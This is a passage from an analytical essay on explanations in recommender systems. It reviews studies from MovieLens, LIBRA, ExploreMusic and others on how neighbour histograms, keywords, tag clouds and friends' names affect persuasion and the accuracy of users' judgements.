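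The explanation that gave the closest neighbour's rating and percentage agreement also scored below the bare sentences, at 4.21. Perhaps people expect "people like you" to share nearly all their opinions, so any accurate figure disappoints them.

The complex graph, which showed the neighbours' ratings together with how similar each neighbour was to the user, had the same problem. It scored 4.36, which is 0.89 below the simple histogram. MovieLens gave closer neighbours more weight, while the histogram counts everyone equally. If the three people who disliked a film were by far the closest matches to Ana, her predicted rating would fall, but her histogram would look the same. The graph was therefore more faithful but less persuasive. Konstan's slides list statistical terms and anything with more than two dimensions among the less compelling designs.

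A company that tested explanations only for acceptance would drop the similarity figures and keep the bars. That may be the right choice for most users, since they learn nothing from a graph they can't read. But Ana would then have no way to tell when "people like you" are not very like her.

### An invented track record

The past-accuracy explanation came second with 5.19. It told users that MovieLens had "predicted correctly 80% of the time" for them, but the researchers had not calculated that figure for each person. The other 20 explanations used actual data.

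So an invented number persuaded people about as well as the neighbours' real ratings. Users could not check it on the spot, and perhaps had no reason to try, since they were judging an imaginary evening out. A regular user might notice over time that the system was wrong more often than it claimed, but a first-time visitor to a shop would have no experience of the system to judge by.

Even a measured score could make a site look better than it is, because someone has to decide what counts as a correct prediction. If being within one star is enough, a high score is easy to reach. In the researchers' later tests, predictions from each film's average rating, which ignore similar people, were typically off by less than a star. A site could therefore advertise an impressive record without using anything it knew about the user.

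A track record also gives people no reason to choose a particular film, because it applies equally to every suggestion on the page, good or bad. It may help people decide whether to trust the site, but Ana can't learn from it why film D is there, or that this prediction comes from two neighbours instead of thirty.

### White boxes and black boxes

Herlocker and colleagues organised these explanations around what users know about the system. In their white-box model, users understand roughly how the system works, and the explanation shows them part of the process, from their own ratings to the combined ratings of their neighbours.

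A white-box explanation can help users notice when a step goes wrong. Ana may have rated only three films, or rated some of them carelessly. Her neighbours may be few or not very similar to her. Half of them may also give the film five stars and the other half one, so that the system predicts a mediocre three. The histogram would show that split, which the prediction alone would hide.

In the black-box model, the system doesn't show how it works, either because the company wants to keep that secret or because it is too complicated to convey. An explanation must then rely on evidence from outside the calculation, such as the system's past accuracy or critics' reviews. Konstan asks why, and when, users should believe a recommendation. In his slides he gives two kinds of answer, which match the two models. A system can reveal its data and process, or it can supply corroborating data and a track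 record.

Neither model clearly won on acceptance. The histogram, a white-box explanation, and past accuracy, a black-box one, scored almost the same. A detailed description of the process, about as white-box as an explanation can be, scored 4.64, hardly more than a sentence with no data. Critics' recommendations, a black-box explanation, scored 4.21. *Explanations in recommender systems*, a set of textbook slides, notes that the critics' authority did not make people more willing to see the film. MovieLens may have attracted people who wanted an alternative to critics.

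The distinction matters more for understanding and faithfulness, because MovieLens used neighbours' ratings in its calculation but not critics' opinions. If Ana reads an accurate quotation from critics who loved film D, she may learn something useful about the film, but she will have the wrong idea of why MovieLens picked it.

The researchers found that some MovieLens users already believed, wrongly, that the system matched films by actors and genres, when it used only ratings. Fans of one action film tend to like others, so a system with no genre data will still recommend action films to them, and its suggestions will look like those of a content-based system.

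Such a mistake can affect how people use the site. Suppose Ana enjoys a western but gives it two stars because she doesn't want her page to fill up with westerns. This might work in a system that matched genres, but in MovieLens it makes her ratings more like those of people who disliked the film, so the system may choose worse neighbours for comedies and thrillers too.

Explanations can correct or reinforce this belief. Ana can at least learn from a histogram headed "Your Neighbors' Ratings for this Movie" that other people's ratings are involved. If an explanation names a favourite actor, she will conclude that the system uses cast information. That explanation scored 4.92, close to the neighbour displays, possibly because it matched what many users already thought the system was doing. It would have been persuasive and easy to understand, but it would have misdescribed how the system chose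 films.

The researchers also warned that a company can deceive shoppers by claiming to give personal recommendations while pushing products it has too many of. Shoppers who think the system is impartial will then give its suggestions more weight than they deserve. White-box explanations make this harder, since the company would have to show neighbours who liked the overstocked product. It could still invent them, as the success of the made-up accuracy figure suggests. The textbook slides also call explanations a double-edged sword, because sellers can use them to steer customers towards whatever suits the business.

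*Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam, Konstan, Riedl and colleagues, 2003) examined how seeing a predicted rating affects the rating people give a film. People tended to move their own rating towards the prediction, whether it was accurate or not, but they could also detect systems that manipulated the predictions. That ability is more helpful to people who use a site regularly and rate films they have seen than to someone buying a single telescope.

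### Did anyone choose better films?

A high score in the first experiment meant that people wanted to see the film. Nobody watched it, so the experiment did not test whether the explanations led people to films they enjoyed. Konstan writes in his slides that "some explanations hurt decision-making", but the experiment shows only that some explanations made people less willing to see the film, which was a better decision if the film was bad.

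In their other experiment, the researchers studied real choices. They gave some MovieLens users, but not others, access to explanations and asked everyone to report on the films they saw. The 210 participants sent in 743 reports, about three and a half each.

Of the 97 people who answered the exit survey, 86 per cent wanted MovieLens to keep the explanations. The researchers took this as evidence that explanations make people more accepting of the system. The first experiment concerned a different kind of acceptance, whether people would follow the advice. People who answer an exit survey are also likely to be keener than those who don't, so the true share may have been lower.

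The proportion of correct choices did not differ significantly between the groups. Herlocker and colleagues called this inconclusive, because they could neither confirm nor rule out that the explanations improved people's choices. They asked for better-controlled studies, perhaps in situations where a wrong decision has more serious consequences than it does when choosing a film.

Their caution was justified, because people outside a laboratory choose films for many reasons. They see a trailer, read a review or go along with their friends' choice, and an explanation on a website may play little part. Reports of films seen also miss cases where an explanation wrongly put someone like Ana off a film she would have loved, because she never saw it.

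The sample was also small for this purpose. If the 743 reports had divided evenly between people with and without explanations, and 70 per cent of the choices in one group were correct, the other group's rate would have had to differ by almost 7 percentage points to be statistically significant. The real threshold would have been higher, because some people submitted several reports and people differ in how well they pick films. The trial would probably have missed an explanation that saved users from one bad film in twenty, though an effect of that size would be useful.

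Asking people afterwards can also mislead researchers, because people shift their ratings towards a prediction they are shown, as Cosley and colleagues found. If a site predicts that Ana will give a film four and a half stars and shows her that figure again when she rates it, her rating may make the recommendation look better than it was. Researchers testing an explanation therefore need to collect the later opinion without showing the prediction again.

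The neighbour histogram was the most persuasive explanation in 2000, but no evidence showed whether it was effective. A later experiment with books found that it inflates people's expectations.

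## Whether similar readers' ratings help people judge a book

In *Explaining Recommendations*, Bilgic and Mooney (2005) tested whether the kind of histogram that did best on MovieLens also helps people judge recommendations. They believed an explanation should help users make an informed judgement about an item, not persuade them to choose it. They ran the experiment on LIBRA, a research system that recommends books.

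### Rating each book twice

The 34 participants judged 53 suggested books between them. They rated each book on a five-point scale from an explanation alone, read its pages on Amazon, and then rated it again.

The researchers compared three explanations. A chart showed how the reader's neighbours had rated the book. A keyword list showed words from the book's description that matched the reader's taste. An influence list showed which of the reader's own earlier ratings had most influenced the suggestion.

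Gedikli, Ge and Jannach, in *Understanding recommendations by reading the clouds*, explain how the keyword method scores a word. It divides the word's frequency in items the reader liked by its frequency in items the reader disliked, then multiplies the result by the number of times the word appears in the new item's description. Suppose "detective" makes up 6 in every 1,000 words describing books Ana liked and 2 in every 1,000 for books she disliked. If the word appears four times in a new book's description, its score is (6 ÷ 2) × 4 = 12. The highest-scoring words go on the list.

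| Explanation | First rating minus second, on average | Correlation between the two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' ratings | +0.74 | −0.02 |
| Keywords | 0 | 0.34 |
| Reader's own influential ratings | 0 | 0.23 |

The neighbour chart led people to overestimate books by about three quarters of a point (95 per cent interval 0.40 to 1.07), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Readers who expected the most from a book after seeing the chart were also no more likely to rate it highly later than readers who expected the least.

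The experiment gives good evidence that the neighbour chart inflated expectations, but weaker evidence that keywords predicted people's later opinions better than the chart did. With 53 pairs of ratings, the true correlation could be between about −0.29 and 0.25 for the chart and between 0.08 and 0.56 for keywords, and these ranges overlap.

### Why the chart nearly always looks good

The system picks books that the neighbours rated highly, so nearly every suggestion comes with a favourable chart, as with the MovieLens histograms. The same ratings might still separate good books from bad ones quite well across the whole catalogue.

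The selection also favours books that were rated highly by chance. Suppose a shop has 10,000 mediocre novels, each rated by two of Ana's neighbours, and each neighbour has a one in five chance of giving a mediocre novel five stars. About 400 of the novels will get five stars from both neighbours and so have a perfect chart. If ten neighbours had rated each novel, the chance of any one novel having a perfect chart would be about one in ten million. A system that ranks books by neighbours' average rating, without allowing for how many neighbours rated each book, will tend to fill the top of Ana's page with books that few of them have rated.

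Even without such extreme cases, a very high score usually overstates how good a book is. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Imagine that a book's score is its true quality for Ana plus some noise, such as a neighbour's good mood or odd taste. Quality and noise can each be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 points from average, all equally likely. A book can then score 2 points above average in three ways:

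| Quality | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | +2 |
| +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 |

The average quality of these books is +1, half of what the score suggests. In general, if quality and noise are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the expected quality of a book is

average + (score − average) × V(q) / (V(q) + V(n))

where V(q) is the variance of quality, a measure of how much it differs between books, and V(n) is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half. A system can shrink its own predictions in this way, but a chart of neighbours' ratings shows the raw figures.

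More neighbours would reduce the noise. In the earlier model, Ana's neighbours correlate at 0.4 with her and with one another. If their ratings are also as spread out as hers, and one neighbour rates a book 2 points above average, Ana can expect to rate it only 0.8 above average. If three neighbours give it that score on average, she can expect to rate it 1.3 above average, and with 33 neighbours, 1.9. A site with many neighbours per book should therefore overstate quality much less, provided that readers look at the whole chart and not just the tallest bar. But Ana still couldn't predict her own opinion very precisely. Even with 33 neighbours, her opinions would be spread around the expected value almost four fifths as widely as with none.

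Keywords are selected in a similar way, since a system that matches words will suggest books that share many words with those Ana has liked. But she can also learn from "detective", "Norway" and "snow" what the book is about. She may be tired of Norwegian detectives, which her old ratings don't show. A chart with 23 satisfied readers gives her nothing to compare with her own taste, which may be why it misled people and the keywords on average did not.

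### An average error of zero

The keyword and influence lists had no average bias, but this alone doesn't make an explanation good. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. In this invented example, a reader rates five books from two explanations and then reads them:

| Book | After reading | From explanation A | From explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
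| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Both explanations have an average error of zero. But explanation A gave the reader no information, so she rated every book a 3, while explanation B let her put the books in nearly the right order. Bilgic and Mooney used correlations to detect this problem. The correlation is 0.90 for B and can't be calculated for A, because the first ratings never vary. Tintarev and Masthoff prefer to average the size of the errors, ignoring their direction, which gives 1.2 points for A and 0.4 for B.

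The LIBRA results are modest by this standard. A correlation of 0.34 means that ratings made from keywords accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in later ratings. The influence list's correlation of 0.23 was not statistically significant, so the list may have worked much like explanation A.

Averaging the size of the errors also has a weakness. People who are unsure can look well informed, because a prediction of 4 on a seven-point scale can never be wrong by more than 3 points. Tintarev and Masthoff had 48 people watch short films of 3 to 30 minutes. One group learned only whether a film was among the top 50 short films on IMDb, a film database. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.09 points, compared with 1.78 for people who read about the film's genre and another of its features, and 1.69 for people whose text was tailored to their preferences. But people who saw only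 the ranking declined to make a prediction 29 per cent of the time, and many of the others picked the middle of the scale. The researchers advise reporting how many people gave no answer, and how the ratings were distributed, alongside any measure of effectiveness.

It is much easier to ask people whether an explanation helped. In *From latent factors to language* (2025), 326 people judged three film recommendations each. Those who saw explanations rated their agreement with the statement "I feel I can make an informed decision" about the film. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) also relied on users' ratings to measure how effective explanations written by language models were. These questions measure what Tintarev and Masthoff call perceived effectiveness, which may overlap with satisfaction.

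People can prefer an explanation that makes them worse at predicting how much they will like something, so a survey of which explanations they like can be a poor guide to which ones help. In a test with digital cameras, Tintarev and Masthoff gave some people a camera's price, brand and type, and gave others the three features each had said mattered most to them. People rated the tailored text higher, at 3.27 out of 7 against 2.38, but their predictions of how they would rate the camera were off by 1.88 points, against 1.14 for people who had the standard text.

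Researchers can also let people choose an item, show them the full catalogue, and count how many switch. Tintarev and Masthoff object that this measure counts all wrong choices equally. If item C suits Ana best, an explanation that moves her from a terrible item A to a good item B does not improve the score.

### Books that nobody read

LIBRA's participants were a small group of students, and some judged more than one book, so the 53 judgements were not fully independent. The students had also rated very few books beforehand, which made it hard for the system to find people who shared their taste. A site with years of data on each reader might produce a neighbour chart that predicts better than LIBRA's, though the selection of highly rated books would still be a problem.

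The greatest weakness is that nobody read the books. People based their second rating on an Amazon page, which includes customers' ratings and reviews as well as a description, so that rating partly reflected other people's opinions too. If those reviews were too favourable, they would have raised the second rating and hidden part of the overestimate. The chart could then have overestimated people's ratings after reading by more than 0.74, and the keyword list might also have led people to expect too much. The comparison between explanations is more reliable than the exact figures, because every explanation was judged against the same second rating.

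Trying an item can change people's minds considerably. In *Do Social Explanations Work?*, Sharma and Cosley (2013) found a correlation of only 0.17 between how much people expected to like music and how much they liked it after listening.

### A bar chart that did not inflate expectations

The camera experiment included a bar chart much like LIBRA's, except that it counted all of a camera's Amazon reviews, not just those by similar people. Of the 370 reviews for the 22 cameras, 88 per cent were good. People rated the cameras an average of 0.77 points lower after seeing the chart than after reading the reviews. Tintarev and Masthoff had expected the chart to cause overestimates, as LIBRA's had with books.

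This doesn't overturn the LIBRA result, because every group in the experiment underestimated the cameras. The average error was −0.78 for the standard text and −1.08 for the tailored text, so the mostly glowing reviews probably raised everyone's second rating. The chart led to about the same bias as the standard text but larger individual errors, averaging 1.77 points against 1.14, though this difference just missed statistical significance. People who saw the chart said they had no opinion of the camera nearly a quarter of the time.

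Some participants also distrusted the charts. One doubted that everybody could rate a camera "good", and another wanted more than six reviews. Others asked what kind of customer had written them, since a beginner and a keen amateur want different cameras. Describing the reviewers as "people like you" would address that question if the description were accurate. People took a chart more seriously if it included some dissent. A system that suggests only well-liked items will rarely show any.

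Other people's opinions can be more useful if the items aren't all favourites. Tintarev and Masthoff (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations*, picked films at random from a set of 59, about half of them in IMDb's top 100. The only explanation one group read was whether the film was on that list, so it could be unfavourable. Their first ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the ratings they gave after reading reviews. This is higher than any of the LIBRA figures, but the group had also seen the film's title and cover, which probably accounts for some of the correlation.

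Overestimates and underestimates also have different consequences. Ana wastes money and several evenings if an explanation oversells a book, but if it undersells one, she misses a book she would have enjoyed and will probably never find out. In earlier work, Tintarev and Masthoff found that people considered overestimates less helpful than underestimates, and that errors mattered more to them with expensive products. An inflated neighbour chart therefore makes the kind of error people mind more, though they mind it less for a paperback than for a camera.

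### Other people's words instead of their ratings

Gedikli and colleagues repeated LIBRA's procedure in 2011 with films and 19 participants. They left out the neighbour chart and compared the keyword list with tag clouds, which show the words users have attached to a film, with the most frequently chosen words in the largest type. In one version, each tag's colour showed whether Ana would probably like or dislike that feature of the film, based on her neighbours' opinions of the same tag.

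| Explanation | First rating minus second, on average | Correlation | Seconds to rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | −0.46 | 0.54 | 31 |
| Tag cloud | −0.13 | 0.79 | 14 |
| Coloured tag cloud | −0.08 | 0.83 | 11 |

The keyword list had no average bias with books, but it made people underestimate films by almost half a point. The researchers attribute this to the change from books to films, but the two studies also used different people and different data. Keyword lists may therefore not be unbiased in general.

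The tag clouds, which also come from other people, did much better. Ana can see from "violence" in large type that many viewers noticed the violence, and decide whether she wants to watch it, whereas a tall bar of favourable ratings shows her only that they approved. But the clouds may have done better partly because their layout was clearer, since the keyword list was a table of words and numbers that took people more than twice as long to use. Each person also saw the same film with several explanations, so what they learned from one could have influenced their rating based on the next.

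Gedikli, Jannach and Ge (2014) followed this with a larger comparison of ten explanation types, including neighbours' ratings. Nunes and Jannach, in *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020), list tag clouds as more effective in that study than both popularity and neighbour explanations. This supports the LIBRA finding for films, although the tag clouds took users more mental effort. Users in both tag-cloud studies received information about the film instead of watching it, as LIBRA's users had with books.

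*Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024) used the same measure in an online questionnaire with 147 responses, mostly from researchers and students. People overestimated items by 0.30 points on a five-point scale when the explanation cited the item's average rating, while their average error with content-based explanations was −0.02. LIBRA's result was in the same direction, but an average rating includes all users, not just neighbours. As with explanation A, the near-zero average error for content-based explanations doesn't show whether people could tell good items from bad ones.

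### One-sided explanations and worse choices

People usually choose between several suggestions, so an explanation that oversells one of them can draw them away from a better one. Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, tested this with 129 people. Participants marked which films on a list of 400 they had seen and liked. A combination of three collaborative filtering methods ranked the films they had not seen. In each of 12 rounds, participants chose one of three films, one each from the top, middle and bottom thirds of their ranking.

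Each film had a title, a poster and a synopsis. In most rounds it also had four short comments drawn from reviews, such as "action-packed" or "predictable". A neutral explanation had two favourable comments and two unfavourable ones. In the slanted rounds, one randomly chosen film had three or four comments of the same kind. These are the shares of choices that went to each film:

| Explanations | Top film | Middle film | Bottom film |
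|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| All neutral | 40% | 28% | 32% |
| Bottom film slanted favourably | 36% | 27% | 38% |
| Bottom film slanted unfavourably | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Top film slanted favourably | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| Top film slanted unfavourably | 37% | 34% | 29% |

A favourable slant raised the bottom film's share from 32 to 38 per cent, and an unfavourable slant lowered the top film's share from 40 to 37 per cent. Balog and colleagues describe these changes of 6 and 3 percentage points as almost 19 per cent and 9 per cent, relative to the neutral shares. Each share has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, so either change could be due to chance.

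Comparing the two slants directly gives stronger evidence. The bottom film won 38 per cent of choices with mostly favourable comments and 21 per cent with mostly unfavourable ones, and the ranges around those figures don't overlap. The top and middle films each gained 12 percentage points in the same comparison. Slanted comments seem to change what people choose, even when they also have a synopsis.

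It is less clear whether the choices got worse, because nobody watched the films. The "top" film was only the one the system expected the person to like most. Someone who hates slow films may have been right to avoid it if a comment said it was very slow. Neutral comments also raised the bottom film's share by 6 points compared with no comments, and a favourable slant added another 6. The researchers suggest that seeing good and bad points together may encourage people to take a risk on a lower-ranked film, but they don't have a firm explanation.

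A neighbour chart resembles the favourable slant because the system picks items that will have good charts. But if all three films have equally good charts, none gains an advantage. The danger is greater when a shop puts a favourable chart beside only some of its products, or when one film's chart looks perfect because it shows only two people's ratings.

Users may not object to slanted explanations. In *Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025), another 129 people compared film explanations that gave only good points with explanations that also mentioned bad ones. They rated the purely positive explanations higher for trust, transparency, satisfaction and effectiveness, so a streaming service that relied on such ratings would have little reason to mention a film's faults. The explanations described features of popular films, and the paper warns that familiarity with the films, or the placement of the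 negative points, may have affected the answers. The study also measured effectiveness by asking people what they thought of the explanations, not by testing how well they predicted their own opinion of a film.

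## Friends' names and "likes" as reasons to try new music

In most of the book and film studies, participants didn't read or watch what they were judging. Having them try the item is easier with music because a song lasts only about three minutes. For *Do Social Explanations Work?*, Sharma and Cosley showed people unfamiliar artists with explanations, some of which named people they knew, and asked whether they would try the artists. Several days later, the participants listened to some of those artists.

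### Five reasons to try an artist

The experiment ran on ExploreMusic, a web application that used participants' Facebook data to list artists their friends had "liked". Each participant picked out at least 30 they didn't know. The 237 participants came from one university and were 20.5 years old on average. They saw each artist's name and picture with one of five randomly chosen explanations, then used a 0-to-10 slider to rate how likely they were to check the artist out.

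To find close friends, the program counted the likes, comments and posts exchanged with each friend in a participant's last 500 Facebook interactions. Of the friends who liked the artist, it named the one with the highest count. If no friend with at least one interaction liked the artist, the program showed no close-friend explanation for that artist, so the two close-friend explanations have far fewer ratings.

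About five days later on average, 175 of the participants listened to three songs by each of a random selection of the artists. This time they saw no explanations. They rated how much they liked each artist, again from 0 to 10.

| Explanation | First ratings | Mean willingness to try | Answers above 5 | Mean liking after listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random friend's name | 1,225 | 2.08 | 14% | 4.57 |
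| Number of friends | 1,203 | 2.12 | 14% | 4.14 |
| Likes from all Facebook users | 1,191 | 2.36 | 18% | 4.86 |
| A close friend's name | 434 | 2.52 | 20% | 4.57 |
| A close friend's name and number of friends | 405 | 2.71 | 24% | 4.63 |

Sharma and Cosley call the effect of the explanations small. They put Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the typical spread of the answers, at about 0.2 between a close friend and a random one. The largest gap in the table, 0.63 points, gives a d of about 0.24. But the share of answers above 5 rose from 14 to 24 per cent, and a music service may care more about the few artists people are keen to try than about the average.

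Naming a close friend alongside a count scored significantly higher than naming a random friend or showing a count of friends. The study gives no firm evidence that a close friend's name alone works better than a random friend's. The researchers also found no correlation between the number of likes shown, from friends or from everyone, and willingness to try the artist. Cialdini's principle predicts that larger numbers of people are more persuasive. Perhaps participants had little idea what a normal number of likes was.

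Skipping artists also made the comparison less fair. People may share more of their taste with close friends, so they might have liked close friends' artists even without seeing the friend's name. The listening ratings don't suggest this, since participants liked close friends' and random friends' artists equally, at 4.57. A more serious problem is that every artist came with an explanation. The study can show that some explanations worked better than others, but not whether a random friend's name worked better or worse than no explanation.

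Sharma and Cosley tried to separate the pull of the explanation from people's own inclinations with a formula for how common each answer x is:

h(x) = a × αe^(−αx) + (1 − a) × N(x; μ, σ)

The first part is a curve that is highest at 0 and falls at a rate set by α. It represents people's own inclination, which for an unknown artist is usually to say no. The second part, N, is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and represents the explanation's influence. The weight a is how heavily the first part counts. It was 0.74 for the number of friends and 0.61 for a close friend plus a count, so in this model the explanation with the close friend had more influence.

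The formula describes how the answers are distributed but not why. An attractive photo could also produce a cluster of answers around 6 or 7. Finding out how large that cluster would have been without explanations would require a comparison group that saw none.

### When a friend's name puts people off

Participants also described what had convinced them. They mentioned good friends most often, in 26 per cent of answers, followed by friends with similar taste in 18 per cent. Overall popularity came up in 13 per cent. One person didn't care about a vague "2 friends" but found names useful because they knew what some of their friends listened to.

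What people know about a friend can also put them off an artist. One participant saw the name of a friend with different taste and "immediately ruled the artist out", but admitted that this might be a mistake. Another was sure they wouldn't look up an artist who resembled a rapper and was recommended by "a younger boy from my high school who thinks he is cool". A third rarely agreed with friends about music, so ignored them and went by the total number of likes.

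An average hides these opposite reactions. If a random friend's name attracts one person and repels another, the mean may hardly change, even though the name strongly affected both. "People with your taste loved this" avoids the problem because it states that the tastes are similar, which readers must judge for themselves when they see a friend's name, and it names nobody they might dislike.

All five statements in the experiment were true, but some reflected how the artists were chosen more accurately than others. Every artist was on the list because at least one friend liked it, and the total number of likes on Facebook played no part. The program also put the artist on the list first and then decided which friend to name. A music service could do the same and pick whichever name was most likely to persuade Ana, without telling her anything false.

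### Why willingness to try hardly predicted liking

After listening, participants' ratings did not differ significantly between the five explanations. Their first and second ratings had a correlation of 0.17, so willingness to try an artist accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in liking. The two ratings would fall on the same side of their averages about 55 per cent of the time by the formula used earlier for neighbours. This is a rough estimate, because the formula assumes that ratings follow a bell curve and the first ratings were bunched near 0.

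The lack of information about the artists probably explains much of this. Participants had chosen artists they didn't know, and they could tell little about how an artist sounds from a name and a photo. Sharma and Cosley expect the two ratings to be closer when a recommendation shows nearly the whole item, as with a picture. They suspect that information about an item helps people judge it, while information about other people mostly persuades them, but they leave the question open.

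The two ratings also measured different things. Ana might expect to like an artist well enough and still not bother to look them up, which could be why liking averaged 4.5 and willingness only 2.3. The difference therefore doesn't show that the explanations undersold the artists, whereas the neighbour chart did oversell books.

Random variation in the ratings explains less. If people gave each rating twice and their two answers correlated at 0.7, correcting for that much noise would raise the correlation of 0.17 only to 0.24.

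The figure of 0.17 covers all five explanations together, so it can't show whether a close friend's name was a better guide than a number. It measures how little people could tell from the whole display, including the explanation, so it also can't show whether they would have judged the artists better or worse from the name and photo alone.

### Friends and well-matched strangers

ExploreMusic compared friends with other friends and with crowds, but not with anonymous neighbours. Bonhard, Sasse and Harries came closer to that comparison in *The devil you know knows best* (2007), using a simulated film recommender. They gave 60 participants information about who was behind each recommendation, and attributed some recommendations to the participants' real friends. Participants overwhelmingly preferred recommenders they knew who also shared their interests and had rated films similarly.

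Overlap in ratings mattered most to people even when they knew the other person. With strangers, they relied on both similar ratings and a similar profile. Familiarity therefore didn't replace evidence of shared taste, which fits the comments from ExploreMusic. "Ben, who agrees with you about most films, loved D" should persuade Ana more than Ben's name alone.

A human source may also seem better because people write better explanations. *Let Me Explain* (Kunkel, Donkers and colleagues, 2019) compared short texts by human advisers with a system's explanations based on similar items. Participants rated the human explanations higher, and the quality of an explanation influenced how much they trusted its source. But the two kinds of explanation differed in content as well as in who wrote them.

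An earlier experiment used one recommendation method and varied only its supposed source. Kunkel, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Related Effects of Expertise and Similarity Cues in Human-Generated Recommendations*, told some of their 88 participants that a person in the next room was choosing films for them. A program actually chose the films for everyone, and the researchers added a 46-second wait to make the story believable.

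Participants rated the source's trustworthiness at 4.47 on average when it was supposedly a person, 4.51 when it was the system, and 3.85 when it was a person marked as having similar taste. The differences were not statistically significant, and with about 22 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the results don't support the idea that people trust an anonymous "person like you" more than a computer.

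People may also resent a system for using their friends' data. *When Recommender Systems Snoop into Social Media, Users Trust them Less* (Sun, Drivas and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 341 people tried a system that recommended fitness plans. The system based its advice on people of similar age, gender and ethnicity, on people with similar exercise preferences, or on the user's own preferences. Each approach had one version that used data from the app and another that used data from social media. Participants saw the social media versions as a threat to their identity and worried more about privacy with them.

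*Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* says the study found that users trusted a system less when explanations revealed that it relied on friends' activities. But according to a press release, *App users wary of health and fitness recommendations based on social media* (2023), more than 96 per cent of those who could switch left the version based on fitness content they themselves had viewed or liked on social media. Versions based on friends were also unpopular. People seem to have objected to the app looking at their social media at all, whether the data was theirs or their friends'.

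If the groups were equal in size, the 96 per cent refers to only about 28 people. People randomly assigned one of six approaches may also switch once they can choose, so the share who left the other five matters too. Fitness is a more sensitive subject than music, and most ExploreMusic participants were comfortable sharing likes, though one worried that showing a single liked artist could misrepresent a friend's taste.

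A friend's name may persuade a user, but a system can usually find strangers whose taste is closer to the user's. In *Cui bono?*, Lee and Brusilovsky (2025) studied 17,368 users of Imhonet, a site popular in Russia and neighbouring countries that let people rate books and films and follow one another. For each user, they found the 20 most similar people among those the user followed, directly or through one other person, and the 20 most similar among everyone else. The second group was the better match for more than 90 per cent of users.

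The outsiders had a large advantage because they came from a much larger pool. The dataset held about 266,000 users but only some 235,000 follows, less than one per user on average. The best 20 people out of a quarter of a million will usually beat the best 20 in a small circle, even if a typical contact has more in common with Ana than a typical stranger does. Imhonet users could follow people without their consent, so many of these contacts may not have been friends.

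A recommender system can search widely among strangers, so their ratings will often predict a listener's taste better than friends' ratings do, but naming a well-chosen friend gives the listener a more convincing reason to try a song. A site could choose a song using strangers' ratings and then name a friend who happens to like it, but the explanation would then misstate why the song was chosen.

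### Whether a cue changes the liking itself

An explanation might change Ana's opinion of a song as well as predict it. In an experiment described in *Explanations and Interface Variations*, a university lecture by Sami (2009), Cosley and colleagues randomly raised some of the predictions shown to MovieLens users, lowered others and left the rest alone. Users shifted their ratings towards the predictions they saw. When people rated a film again, they were consistent only about 60 per cent of the time, which left plenty of room for a suggestion to influence their ratings.

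People normally rate a film after seeing it, so a prediction on the rating page can't have changed how much they enjoyed it at the time. It may have changed their memory of the film, or just the number they gave. Sharma and Cosley think the effect was probably short-lived, because the prediction was on the screen while people were rating. They therefore hid the explanations and waited several days before the listening test.

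They conclude that the explanations had lost their influence by then, but they have too few ratings to establish this. Ratings with a close friend and a count were 0.63 points higher than with a random friend before listening, and 0.06 points higher afterwards. The later comparison uses 122 and 192 ratings, so its margin of error is about 0.67 points. An effect as large as the one before listening would just fit within that margin.

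In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) first asked 30 participants which songs they liked and disliked. Immediately before each ten-second excerpt, a recommendation system then told participants that they would like it or dislike it. Participants used three such systems, whose predictions matched their real taste 80, 50 or 20 per cent of the time.

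A "dislike" cue lowered ratings of songs people liked by 0.78 points on a 1-to-9 scale, and a "like" cue raised ratings of songs they disliked by 0.55. Cues were unrelated to the listener's taste only in the 50 per cent system, but taste is unlikely to explain the shifts because the researchers compared liked songs only with other liked songs, and disliked songs only with other disliked songs.

Participants trusted the more accurate systems more, and the differences appeared within the first ten songs. But the main analysis showed no sign that cues from a trusted system had more influence. A second analysis compared each song with the rating it had received under the 50 per cent system. It showed that "dislike" cues lowered ratings by 0.26 points more in the most accurate system than in the least accurate one. This is fairly weak evidence that trust matters, since the difference appeared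 only in the second analysis and not for "like" cues.

The cue came before the music, so it could have changed how listeners heard the song or only the answer they gave. Cheung and colleagues also recorded brain activity and found that alpha brain waves were weaker during liked songs than disliked ones. They found no such difference between songs that followed "like" and "dislike" cues. This hints that the cue changed the answer more than the experience, though the difference between liked and disliked songs was only just significant.

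These cues didn't mention other people, so they were not social-proof explanations, and a streaming service is unlikely to tell Ana that she will dislike a song. But a friend's name may sometimes create that expectation by accident, as the name of the boy from high school did.

Even if a cue changes only what people report, it can start a loop like the one on Amazon's product pages. Sami notes that manipulated predictions can partly sustain themselves. If Ana clicks "Like" on a song partly because the page mentioned Ben, her name may appear beside the song when the service suggests it to Carla.

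## How well other people's taste in jokes predicts your own

A friend's name can make people keener to try something, but the friend may still be a poor judge of what they will enjoy. In *Making sense of recommendations*, Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) compared how well strangers, friends, relatives and a recommender system predicted which jokes a person would find funny. They chose jokes because people should have many advantages over a computer in predicting what someone will find funny. The system used only ratings, so its success depended on how well other people's taste in jokes predicts one person's.

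### Four ratings and eight guesses

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, described one of the experiments in a column in Valley News (2016) before the paper came out. The researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors at a Chicago museum, most of them friends or relatives. Everyone rated the same 12 jokes without seeing their partner's screen. The partners then swapped computers, saw four of each other's ratings, and predicted the other eight.

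The system drew on ratings of these jokes by 454 people. It modelled how people's ratings of any four jokes related to their ratings of the rest. A simple way to do this is to predict the rating of a new joke, j, as

p(j) = b₀ + b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + b₃r₃ + b₄r₄

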